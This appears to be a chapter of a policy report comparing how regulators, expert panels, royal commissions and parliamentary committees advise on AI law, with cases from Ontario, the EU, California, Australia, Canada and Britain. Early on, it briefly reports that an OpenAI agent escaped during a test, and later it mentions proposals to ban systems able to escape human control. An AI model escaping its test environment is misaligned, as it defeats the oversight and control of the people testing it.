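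*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the European Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The public may never see most of the answers, because the AI Office must protect trade secrets. A law reform commission gets weaker evidence but can usually publish it, so other people can dispute it.

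A regulator's own statute also limits its questions. The AI Act has a research exemption, which lawyers told reporters puts testing out of the AI Office's reach, even though OpenAI's agent had escaped during a test. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, considered the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may be right, but she was defending a law that her own officials enforce. Other regulators have an incentive to describe gaps in the law as serious, because filling them would give those regulators more power.

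### Ontario's joint principles

In January 2026 Ontario's public bodies were still waiting for binding rules on AI. The Act that resulted from Bill 194 had left the details to regulations. Scassa, a law professor, saw "no obvious movement" on drafting the AI regulations in the commentary *Ontario's Information & Privacy and Human Rights Commissioners issue joint Principles*. On 21 January the province's privacy commissioner and its human rights commission published six principles of their own.

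In *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission say that AI systems must be valid and reliable, safe, protective of privacy, supportive of human rights, transparent and accountable. In their view, institutions should assess a system before using it and regularly afterwards, switch it off if it becomes unsafe, and tell people when they are dealing with AI. People should be able to have an automated decision reviewed, and to choose a human decision-maker if the decision is high-risk. Institutions should also avoid using one system uniformly on diverse groups, because treatment that looks neutral can still discriminate. The two bodies also want a human to be able to intervene in real time, but they do not explain how to keep that person from becoming passive.

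Staff of the two bodies wrote the principles together after studying provincial, national and international laws and frameworks. In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Interview on Principles for the Responsible Use of AI in Ontario* (2026), a human rights official described this work but did not mention a public consultation. A law reform commission would normally have let hospitals, universities and software suppliers comment on a draft. The principle on uniform use is so broad that they might well have asked what they were supposed to do instead.

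The two bodies also wrote to the head of Ontario's public service to compare the principles with the government's directive, which applies to ministries and provincial agencies. Their letter, the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, presents the two documents as complementary. For example, the directive requires a system to work as intended, and the principles add that an institution should verify this independently rather than rely on the vendor's assurances.

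The principles are not binding, and institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt them. But the two bodies will use them to assess whether institutions are meeting their obligations under binding privacy and human rights law. A hospital that ignored the principles would not break the law by doing so, but it could find a patient's complaint harder to answer. Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, told Global News that she still wanted the government's regulations "sooner rather than later" because they would bind public institutions across the province (*Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*).

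The principles also call for an independent oversight body with the power to enforce them. Kosseim's office would be an obvious candidate for that role, so it has an interest in the recommendation. The regulators' case is more convincing because the Law Commission of Ontario, which did not stand to gain such power, had proposed an independent AI commissioner in 2024.

Ontario's experience only partly supports the idea that regulators notice problems first. The privacy commissioner's office has investigated software that watches students during exams, AI tools that write up medical appointments, and campus vending machines that detect faces. A law reform commission would probably not have heard about the vending machines. But the Law Commission of Ontario published its general study of AI in government in June 2022, eleven months before the two regulators issued their first joint statement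 on the subject. Regulators can learn from complaints which products are causing trouble now, but complaints are less useful for finding a weakness in the law that affects many products.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI involved far more outside participants. The AI Act sets broad duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks of the most powerful models, and the code explains how developers can meet them. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced.

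Independent experts wrote the code, and the AI Office organised the process. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including academics, civil society groups, safety experts, national governments and the companies that develop the models. The experts started in autumn 2024 and published three drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025. They missed their original target of May, so developers had the final version only about three weeks before the duties took effect.

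Digital Watch Observatory's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the experts drafting the code left performance indicators out of the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final version. They tightened the reporting commitments instead. Without indicators, outsiders have fewer fixed measures for comparing companies.

A voluntary code also gives companies leverage that they lack when a law reform commission consults them, because they can refuse to sign a code they dislike. To encourage them to sign, the European Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, while other developers must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

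Most of the large Western developers have signed the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The list had 28 names in April, but none of the major developers had left it by September. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, nor are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers.

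The AI Office can keep explaining the code without returning to the legislature. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is a detailed guide to one of the code's commitments. It includes a checklist for deciding who in a company oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the controls work. A law reform commission can also publish guidance, but it cannot later ask companies whether they followed it.

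Checking the answers is harder. Some civil society groups and researchers complained in a November open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number of staff in the evaluation unit at 36, less than half the total staff of the English law commission. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

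### How the two compare

| Test | Ontario principles | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from ministers | Fairly strong: the privacy commissioner answers to the legislature, though the cabinet appoints the human rights commission | Mixed: outside experts wrote the code, but the EU's executive ran the process, approved the result and enforces the Act |
| Independence from those regulated | Strong: the two bodies wrote the principles themselves | Moderate: developers helped shape the code, and signatories belong to a taskforce chaired by the AI Office |
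| Consultation | Weak: mainly a review of existing laws and frameworks | Strong: a large and varied group, with several drafts |
| Uptake | Unclear among institutions; the two bodies use the principles themselves | Strong on paper, but hard to verify |
| Speed | 32 months after the first joint statement | Less than ten months of drafting |
| Range | Privacy and discrimination, mainly in public bodies | Transparency, copyright and the most serious risks of general-purpose models |

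The Ontario regulators' independence matters most when the government itself uses AI. They could publish their principles without waiting for the government's rules.

The EU code took much less time than most law reform projects, but its drafters could start from an Act that had already settled the main political choices. A regulator can write guidance quickly once a legislature has enacted the duties that the guidance explains. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, one month after the English commission first suggested a project on automated decisions, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026. The process from proposal to first requests took more than five years, about as long as Green's estimate for an English law reform project.

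### Gaps between mandates

The European Commission's response to Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, shows how far a regulator can stretch its existing powers. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation after manipulated sexual images appeared on the network, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, because the AI Act did not yet ban systems that make such images. But a law about platforms is poorly suited to dealing with someone who sells a stand-alone app for making them, so legislators had to amend the AI Act. The new ban took effect on 2 December.

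Regulators have even less power over private law, the rules on what people and companies owe each other. If the AI Office fined OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, the fine would not compensate Hugging Face. Hugging Face's right to damages would depend on contract and negligence law, which the AI Office does not administer. Ontario's privacy commissioner can investigate how a university uses exam-monitoring software, but cannot decide whether a student wrongly accused of cheating may sue the software's maker.

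Guidance can help a little in such cases. A judge deciding whether a developer took reasonable care might treat the EU code as evidence of good practice. But a developer that complied with the code could also cite its compliance as proof that it had been careful. Neither use of the code would close the liability gap that remains when everyone has been careful.

A regulator can at least report a gap in regulation. In *Information and Privacy Commissioner urges government to close regulatory gaps* (2025), Ontario's commissioner, Kosseim, asked the province to address AI being used "without clear rules or oversight". Seven months later, when she and the human rights commission published their principles, she was still waiting for the regulations.

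### Can regulators co-operate?

Regulators can reply that no single mandate has to cover everything if they work together. Scassa argues that AI issues do not fall neatly within one regulator's jurisdiction, and Ontario's principles are a good example of a joint response. A hospital can read one document instead of reconciling separate advice on privacy and discrimination.

Regulators can also co-operate on enforcement. Law Times' *IPC says it expects steady government progress in implementing recommendations* reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner recently took her office's first coordinated enforcement action with her counterpart in Alberta. It concerned a data breach at PowerSchool, an education technology company, that affected almost four million students, parents and teachers in Ontario. The two offices already had similar powers, so they could deal with the same company together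 while each acted under its own law.

The EU has a permanent body for this work, the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states. The AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the AI Act, so they could easily apply it differently. The board has had some practical influence, since it joined the European Commission in confirming that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. Uuk reports that at the board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, members approved new rules for electing a chair and compared their experience of banned practices, market surveillance and supervised testing schemes. Such exchanges should make enforcement more consistent, but the board cannot extend the Act to research or create a right to compensation.

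Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has the same limit. It brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and finance, who can agree on consistent advice to companies. But each regulator still applies its own statutes, and a problem that none of those statutes covers stays uncovered until Parliament acts.

Regulators can also co-operate with a law reform commission, which can study areas of law outside the regulators' mandates. The joint principles now refer institutions to the voluntary impact assessment that Ontario's human rights commission developed with the Law Commission of Ontario. An institution that skips such an assessment may have to explain why if the human rights commission later examines its AI system.

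## Expert panels and one-off inquiries as advisers

A government whose regulators cannot answer a question about AI can ask outside experts. It can choose people who understand the technology, whereas members of the English commission must have legal backgrounds.

Some panels only assess evidence and leave governments to decide what to do, while others recommend policy. A royal commission can do both, and usually has the legal power to make witnesses answer. A few governments also keep standing advisers on economics or regulation, who work much like a law reform commission but are not mainly lawyers.

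### Evidence without recommendations

Suppose a panel finds that pre-release tests often miss dangerous behaviour in AI models. A legislature could respond by requiring more tests, making developers pay for any harm, keeping some models off the market, or leaving the law alone. The finding is relevant to all of these options, but choosing between them also involves knowing what the law already requires and deciding how much risk to accept.

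The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, by design. Governments commissioned it after their summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the work, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. By that autumn the writers thought a yearly report too slow, so they published two shorter updates, in October and November. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. The English commission could also publish short updates between full reports if it had a standing reference on AI.

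Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations panel with a similar task, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must keep disclosing any conflicts of interest. The panel, which may not consider military AI, publishes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and can add thematic briefs.

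The panel's members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States called the panel and a linked series of intergovernmental meetings a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN regional information centre's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine abstained and complained that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian state institutions.

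The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. The panel warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to the United Nations (2026), it also found that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI but may get clear evidence too late to act on it. Collingridge described much the same dilemma in 1980.

Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the panel and waited 21 months for its first report. They spent almost 17 of those months settling its terms and choosing its members. The Victorian Law Reform Commission completed its whole inquiry into AI in courts in the same time. A permanent body ought to avoid the slow start, although the English commission waited far longer for approval of its project on automated decisions.

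Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, says the co-chairs left out policy recommendations to keep the panel to the evidence and prevent its work from becoming politicised. This is a reasonable precaution, but the United States had objected to the panel before the panel wrote anything. The lack of recommendations also means that no government has to explain why it did nothing, and nobody can measure uptake.

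Law reform commissions could still use these reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its task as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, so a commission's lawyers could use its work to check whether an expert at a consultation meeting was stating a settled fact or one side of an argument. But the panel synthesises existing research, so it is unlikely to help with a question such as how a particular police force's software reaches its results. According to Mila, the panel also found the evidence on AI's environmental footprint and its effects on the wider economy too uneven for firm conclusions.

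### California's working group

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He then asked a group of experts to provide evidence and help the state find another policy approach.

Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court. They combined technical and legal knowledge from the start, which Ontario's commission did not manage in its criminal justice project. But they were less detached than law commissioners. Li had founded an AI company and publicly opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed.

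The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments for about three weeks and finished in June. It favoured more disclosure by developers, reporting of serious incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and for independent researchers who test models. It also advised lawmakers to keep the thresholds for these duties adaptable. It did not endorse or draft a bill.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, already had a new bill before the legislature, and in July he added duties that drew on the group's advice. Newsom signed the bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

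| Stage | California's frontier AI law | Britain's self-driving vehicles law |
|---|---|---|
| Start to final report | Under 9 months | About 46 months (from the review's launch in March 2018) |
| Report to Act | Just over 3 months | 28 months |
| Act to commencement | 3 months | 38 to 43 months (planned) |
| Whole process | 15 months | More than 9 years (planned) |

The working group deserves only part of the credit for this speed. The legislature had spent much of 2024 debating SB 1047, so its members knew the subject. Wiener had a bill ready to amend, and the governor who had asked for the advice also decided whether to sign it. SB 53 also does less than the British scheme. It mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it uses existing state agencies. The British scheme decides who is responsible when a car drives itself, and officials must build a system for approving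 vehicles before the scheme can operate.

Most of the group's main ideas became law, but in a limited form. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Employees who work on those risks gain whistleblower protection. The law does not require independent audits or protect outside researchers who test a model without the developer's permission.

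It also leaves open who should compensate people harmed by a model. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but victims do not receive the money. A law reform commission would have been better suited to work on that question, but it would almost certainly have missed the deadline.

### Canada's 30 days

Canada's federal government allowed far less time, opening a 30-day "national sprint" on 1 October 2025 to collect ideas for a new AI strategy. Task force members consulted their networks and wrote advice, while the public answered an online questionnaire. More than 11,000 people took part, and officials used AI models to help sort the answers.

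Civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter that a month was too short. They also thought the task force leaned towards industry and the questions took wider use of AI for granted. Some critics later organised their own consultation.

The number of responses shows that people can answer a questionnaire quickly. But a month favours organisations that already have a position and staff to write it up. It also leaves no time for people to criticise a draft in a second round. The English commission normally allows three months.

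A one-month process is easier to defend for a strategy than for a statute, because a strategy mainly sets priorities and spending, and ministers can revise it easily. Such a process would be a poor way to settle the burden of proof in a claim against an AI developer.

### South Australia's royal commission

South Australia has chosen a more formal kind of inquiry, a royal commission into AI. Its premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced it on 10 August 2026, after a trip to the United States where he met OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple. He put the cost at about A$3 million, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). That is slightly more than one year's share of the extra A$10.8 million the federal government is giving the Australian Law Reform Commission over four years.

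*Changing South Australia's Royal Commissions Laws* (2021), published on the state government's YourSAy consultation website, distinguishes royal commissions that investigate a controversy from those that help to form policy. Both can hold public hearings, call witnesses under oath and compel them to provide evidence. The AI inquiry is a policy commission. Ministers said in the Government of South Australia's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence* that it should propose solutions and not "look retrospectively into issues from a judicial or legal perspective".

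The power to compel evidence would help the commissioners get what companies don't want to volunteer. They could, for example, demand a supplier's own tests of software that a public hospital uses. Such a demand would be harder to enforce against a developer's head office in California. The commissioners may also decide that companies will speak more freely at a roundtable than under oath. *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026), from South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet, sets out an engagement plan consisting of submissions, community forums, surveys, industry roundtables and targeted consultations.

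The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who led Australia's national workplace tribunal. The other commissioners are Christopher Manning, a leading researcher on AI and language at Stanford, and Kate Pounder, the first chief executive of Australia's main technology industry association. Together they know much more about AI and employment than a typical law reform commission.

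They also have closer ties to the industry. Pounder has worked with OpenAI, according to The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026). Manning is a partner in the investment firm AIX Ventures and works for Moonlake AI, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026). The state also recently signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. These ties don't prove bias, and people who know how AI companies work may ask better questions. But the ties make it important for the commissioners to declare their interests whenever their advice would affect those companies.

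The terms of reference are very wide, covering productivity, employment, schools, public services, regulation and the effects of AI on democracy. The commissioners may recommend changes to policy, legislation or institutions, but must consider the need for practical action in the short to medium term.

The royal commission announced in August was to examine AI infrastructure, including its water use and its effect on the electricity grid, but Information Age reports that the final terms of reference exclude infrastructure such as data centres. Residents of Tailem Bend, where a company had bought land for AI computing, had already complained that developers were proposing large data centres without consulting them. Royal commissioners may be free to reach their own conclusions, but ministers decide what they may examine, just as they do when they send a reference to Australia's federal law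 reform commission.

The commissioners started on 1 October, as planned, and must report by 1 July 2027. They have nine months to cover most of the state's economy and public services, whereas Victoria's commission needed 21 months for courts and tribunals alone. They will probably have time to identify what needs to change in legislation, but not to work out the details. The state government says it will not delay any AI rules while it waits for the report.

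### Standing advisers outside the law

The Regulatory Horizons Council was the closest British equivalent of a law reform commission for new technology. Ministers set up this small committee of outside experts to look ahead at new technologies and recommend changes to regulation. It reported on drones, genetic technologies and neurotechnology, and in 2022 on AI in medical devices.

Its advice on fusion power was a clear success. In 2021 the council recommended that existing environmental and safety regulators oversee future fusion plants, without the site licences that nuclear power stations need. The government agreed, and Parliament removed the licensing requirement in the Energy Act 2023. No commercial fusion plant existed, so the council was advising in anticipation, as the Law Commission did on self-driving vehicles. Both sets of advice took about the same time to become law after the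 reports.

The council had no statute of its own, so ministers could replace it without a new Act, which they could not do with the Law Commission. In October 2024 a new government created a Regulatory Innovation Office inside its science and technology department and gave it the council's functions. Officials there can press regulators to act from day to day, which outside experts could not easily do. But they work for ministers who want new products to reach the market sooner, and are less free to recommend something those ministers would dislike.

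Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, has its own Act and a permanent staff. Like the country's law reform commission, it holds inquiries at the government's request and publishes its proposals for comment. In an interim report in August 2025, it raised the possibility of a copyright exception for text and data mining, which could let AI developers copy protected works to train their models without asking the owners.

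Writers, musicians and publishers objected strongly. In October the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception before the Productivity Commission had finished its inquiry. The commission's final report in December dropped the idea and suggested that the government wait three years before reviewing copyright and AI. Pressure to protect creators has since grown, and in October 2026 a parliamentary inquiry urged the government to ensure that they are paid and keep control of their work, as reported in The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026).

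A law reform commission might have done no better. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended a broad exception for "fair use" of copyright works in a 2014 report, and the Productivity Commission supported it in 2016, but no government has enacted it. Economists can estimate what an exception would add to output, and lawyers can explain how it would fit with existing rights. But ministers still have to decide whether developers or creators should gain, and creators have been better at persuading them.

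The Productivity Commission's advice on AI regulation in its 2025 interim report seemed more successful. The commission asked the government to pause its plans for mandatory rules on high-risk AI until officials had checked existing law for gaps. Ministers dropped those plans in December. But by August 2026 the prime minister was planning legal requirements for AI use and data centres, InDaily reports. The advice would have counted as a clear success at the end of 2025, though it might not have eight months later.

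### Who follows up the advice

Critics of temporary panels object that once the panels disband, nobody is left to defend their advice. In September 2026, for example, Australia was still waiting for the framework on automated decisions, but the Robodebt royal commission had closed long before, so its members had no official role in pressing for it.

South Australia's opposition leader, Ashton Hurn, raised a similar problem when Malinauskas announced the new inquiry. A parliamentary committee had already made 15 recommendations on AI, and Hurn asked how many the government had carried out before it spent A$3 million on "many of the same questions again". Hurn had a political reason to ask. But a parliament is as permanent as any law reform commission, and apparently no one had publicly followed up on its advice either.

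In California, other people took over the work. Wiener put much of the advice into SB 53, which requires the state's technology department to consider every year, starting in 2027, whether the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers need updating. This review helps keep the definitions current, but it doesn't cover the recommendations that the legislature left out, such as protection for outside researchers, and the working group no longer has an official role in reviving them.

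The UN panel will have more chances to repeat its advice, because its members serve until February 2029 and report every year. But the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027. The UN must also support the panel from existing resources and voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations.

A law reform commission still has staff to explain an old report, and in England ministers must also account for it to Parliament, though neither guarantees an answer. A government that prefers a temporary inquiry could decide in advance who will report on progress, as ministers do in England. South Australia has time to do this before July 2027. Its Office for Artificial Intelligence could publish a yearly account of what ministers had done about each recommendation, and the state's university-based law reform institute could check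 it.

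## Legislative committees as advisers

A parliament that wants advice on AI can also ask some of its own members to study the subject. Unlike law commissioners or outside experts, these members can question a minister in public and later vote on the minister's bill.

A committee conducts an inquiry by inviting written evidence on a subject, questioning witnesses at public hearings and publishing recommendations. The parties share the committee's seats, usually roughly in proportion to their seats in the chamber. In many parliaments, a member who disagrees with the majority can publish a separate opinion. Committees rarely draft bills, and the government can ignore their recommendations.

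Once ministers have introduced a bill, committee members go through it clause by clause and vote on amendments, as Ontario's justice committee did when it rejected stronger AI rules for Bill 194. Members can change the bill itself, which gives them more direct power over the law than they have in an inquiry. But they have to start from the minister's text, often on the minister's timetable.

### Australia's Senate inquiry

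On 26 March 2024 the Australian Senate set up a temporary committee on adopting AI and gave it until 19 September to report. Its six members were two senators from the governing Labor Party, two from the opposition Coalition, one from the Greens and one independent. A Labor senator chaired the committee, but the government had no majority. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) records that the committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings.

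Two days before the deadline, the Senate extended it to 26 November so that members could see whether AI affected the American election. They concluded that AI had made no significant difference.

The hearings showed the limits of questioning companies in public, and a law reform commission would probably have learned no more than the senators did. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock (2024) complained that Google, Meta and Amazon "were not forthcoming". According to McGrath and Reynolds in *Dissenting report*, Meta's representatives did not answer when senators asked whether the company had trained its AI on private messages.

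The committee made 13 recommendations. The government replied on 1 April 2026, more than 16 months after the report was due, although the Senate asks for replies within three months.

| Recommendation | Coalition senators | Government's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: a new Act for high-risk uses of AI, covering general-purpose models | Only as a last resort; a list of high-risk uses is unnecessary if the principles are sound | Existing laws remain the foundation; no new Act promised |
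| 4: more support for Australian AI | Agreed that it was important | Lists grants and other programmes |
| 5: treat AI that affects rights at work as high-risk | Opposed | Talks with business and unions; no such definition |
| 6: apply health and safety law to AI at work | Supported, for genuine safety risks | A review is considering it |
| 7: consult workers and employers | Supported | Promises to continue |
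| 8–10: consult creators, and make developers disclose and pay for copyright works | Supported more consultation; urged developers to be open | Rules out a copyright exception for data mining; still discussing licences |
| 11: a right to ask how an automated decision was made | Undecided | Still considering it |
| 12: a legal framework for government ADM, and a body to monitor it | Undecided | Drafting the framework; gives no details of a monitoring body |
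| 13: coordinated planning for AI infrastructure | Supported | Developing voluntary principles with the states |

The Australian Government (2026) grouped its replies to the 13 recommendations by theme, without marking any as accepted or rejected, and mostly described what it was already doing. It said it had accepted the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations on ADM, which the committee had repeated in its twelfth recommendation. But ministers had accepted those in 2023, a year before the committee reported, so the committee deserves little credit for that decision.

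Some of the minority's advice matched later policy better than the majority's. McGrath and Reynolds wanted an AI Act only to fill gaps that changes to existing laws could not. The Labor government later took a similar position, although a committee chaired by a Labor senator had made the opposite its main recommendation. Pocock, who otherwise backed the whole report and wanted faster action, asked the government to fund a national AI safety centre. The government has since committed A$29.8 million over four years to an AI Safety Institute. Neither match proves that the senators influenced the government, because the Productivity Commission had also advised ministers to look to existing law first, and other countries already had safety institutes.

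A minister could also see from the separate opinions where a bill would meet resistance. The Australian Greens wanted officials to use automated decision-making without human intervention only where it would leave the people concerned better off. The Coalition worried about red tape and weak productivity. An English Law Commission report contains no such warning, because all five commissioners must agree to it.

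The delay also meant that the reply relied on outdated evidence. To reassure workers, the government cited an analysis that predicted AI's largest effects on jobs were at least a decade away. That analysis was based on the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI first released in March 2023.

On 20 August 2026, Hastie, Duniam and Violi welcomed the government's support for a new committee of both houses (*Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It will examine, among other things, whether existing laws are adequate, a question the Senate committee had already studied. According to Senator James McGrath, an earlier Coalition motion for a joint committee failed when Labor and the Greens voted against it. Elected members can therefore study AI without a formal reference from a minister, but they need enough votes to set up a committee.

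### Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights

The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights is permanent and can choose its own inquiries. It has six members from each House of Parliament. When it reported, six of the twelve were Labour, three were Conservative, two were Liberal Democrats and one belonged to no party. Unlike the Law Commission, the committee can require people to submit documents and appear as witnesses.

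The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its AI inquiry in July 2025 and published its report 14 months later, on 14 September 2026. It received over 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. Its witnesses included academics, campaigners, lawyers and regulators, and Karen Yeung, a law professor, was its specialist adviser. At the last session, in February, members questioned the AI minister and executives from Meta and Microsoft, as described in Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

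The committee found that British law deals with AI mainly once somebody is using it, and so puts the burden on users instead of designers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block a dangerous one, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the report. Its main proposal was an AI Bill with these parts:

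- heavier duties for riskier systems, and light ones for tasks such as planning a party
- bans on some uses, including subliminal techniques and software that infers people's emotions
- official approval before anyone supplies or uses a system that poses a high risk to human rights
- duties on every company in the supply chain to look for risks and deal with them
- a duty to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and stronger safeguards for automated decisions
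- a single independent AI regulator with power to punish companies

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations and 39 conclusions from the committee, but no draft clauses. That leaves a lot of legal work. For example, the committee would ban "inappropriate" profiling and leave the details to a public consultation. A drafter would then have to define "inappropriate" clearly enough for a police force to know whether its own software is banned. The committee also proposed to prohibit the development of very powerful systems that risk widespread and serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. To apply that ban, somebody would have to decide how to recognise such a system before a company had built it.

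On other points the committee reasoned much as a law commission might. It admitted that no report could keep pace with AI, and preferred to put broad principles in the Act and supplement them with codes of practice that officials could update. It also thought that having a human present did not by itself make human involvement meaningful, which is close to the commissions' argument about passive drivers.

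The Joint Committee on Human Rights is permanent, but its members change. Eight members attended a hearing with legal witnesses on 17 December 2025, according to the committee's transcript. Four of them had left the committee by the time it published its report nine months later. The new members could read the evidence but had not questioned those witnesses. Law commissioners also leave, though usually after several years, and their legal staff can continue a project.

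### Waiting for the government's answer

The government missed its two-month deadline of 14 November 2026 for replying to the Joint Committee. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, complained that ministers had still not responded. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also says the deadline passed "with no commitments".

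More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The idea came from Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee. The day after the committee reported, the government said that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

Committees do get government replies on AI. In May, the Communications and Digital Committee welcomed one confirming that ministers no longer favoured a broad copyright exception for training AI (*Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). But ministers had announced that change in March, so the reply mostly recorded a decision they had already made.

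A second British report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in the law on the most advanced AI. For instance, government testers have no legal right to examine a model before release, and nobody has the power to stop a dangerous one. The MPs also found that people harmed by AI had inadequate means of redress, and the Law Commission is covering part of this problem in its product liability consultation. The two committees worked on overlapping subjects and reported two months apart, so ministers now have two sets of proposals to reconcile.

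Twelve days later, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other committees question the Prime Minister. He announced four principles for AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people must be able to control AI and step in, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve good purposes and be kept out of the wrong hands. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, but no AI Bill.

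Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report. Burnham instead credited the government's AI Security Institute and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The committee's influence is therefore uncertain. But Byrne was able to ask the Prime Minister in public whether AI companies would accept the principles, while a law commissioner whose report has gone unanswered can only write a letter.

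### A Canadian bill that never left committee

In Canada, a committee spent a long time on an AI bill without producing a law or a report. Ministers introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for businesses. The Act would have imposed duties on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, but it left that term to be defined in later regulations. Ministers held no public consultation on the Act before introducing it.

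The House of Commons industry committee began its hearings in September 2023. At the first hearing, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said he intended to amend the bill. Members did not receive the full wording of his AI amendments until late November, so witnesses spent two months commenting on a text the government was preparing to change. The amendments named seven classes of high-impact system, including AI used in hiring, health care and policing, and added duties for general-purpose AI.

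Members started voting on individual clauses in spring 2024. The privacy provisions came first, and the parties disagreed about them, particularly about a proposed new tribunal. The committee was still working on those provisions when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed before members had voted on the AI part.

A law reform commission could have found earlier that the Canadian bill did not define which systems its duties covered, because readers of a consultation paper would have asked. Canada's federal commission could not help, since it did not resume work until a year after ministers introduced the bill. A commission could not have prevented the session from ending, but it can continue a project after a session ends and publish its findings. The Canadian committee left transcripts of its hearings but never reported its conclusions.

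### Who should make choices of value

AI policy involves choices between things that people value differently, such as economic growth and safety, or convenience and privacy. Legal research cannot show which matters more. This is an argument for elected committees, whatever their speed or expertise, because voters can remove politicians whose choices they dislike but cannot remove law commissioners.

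The business committee applied this argument to AI risk. It concluded that "Government, accountable to Parliament" must decide which risks society should accept, with researchers informing those decisions. Burnham similarly said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future.

A law commission's defenders can reply that it only makes recommendations and Parliament still decides. British politicians rejected their commission's view on a question of values when they made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes.

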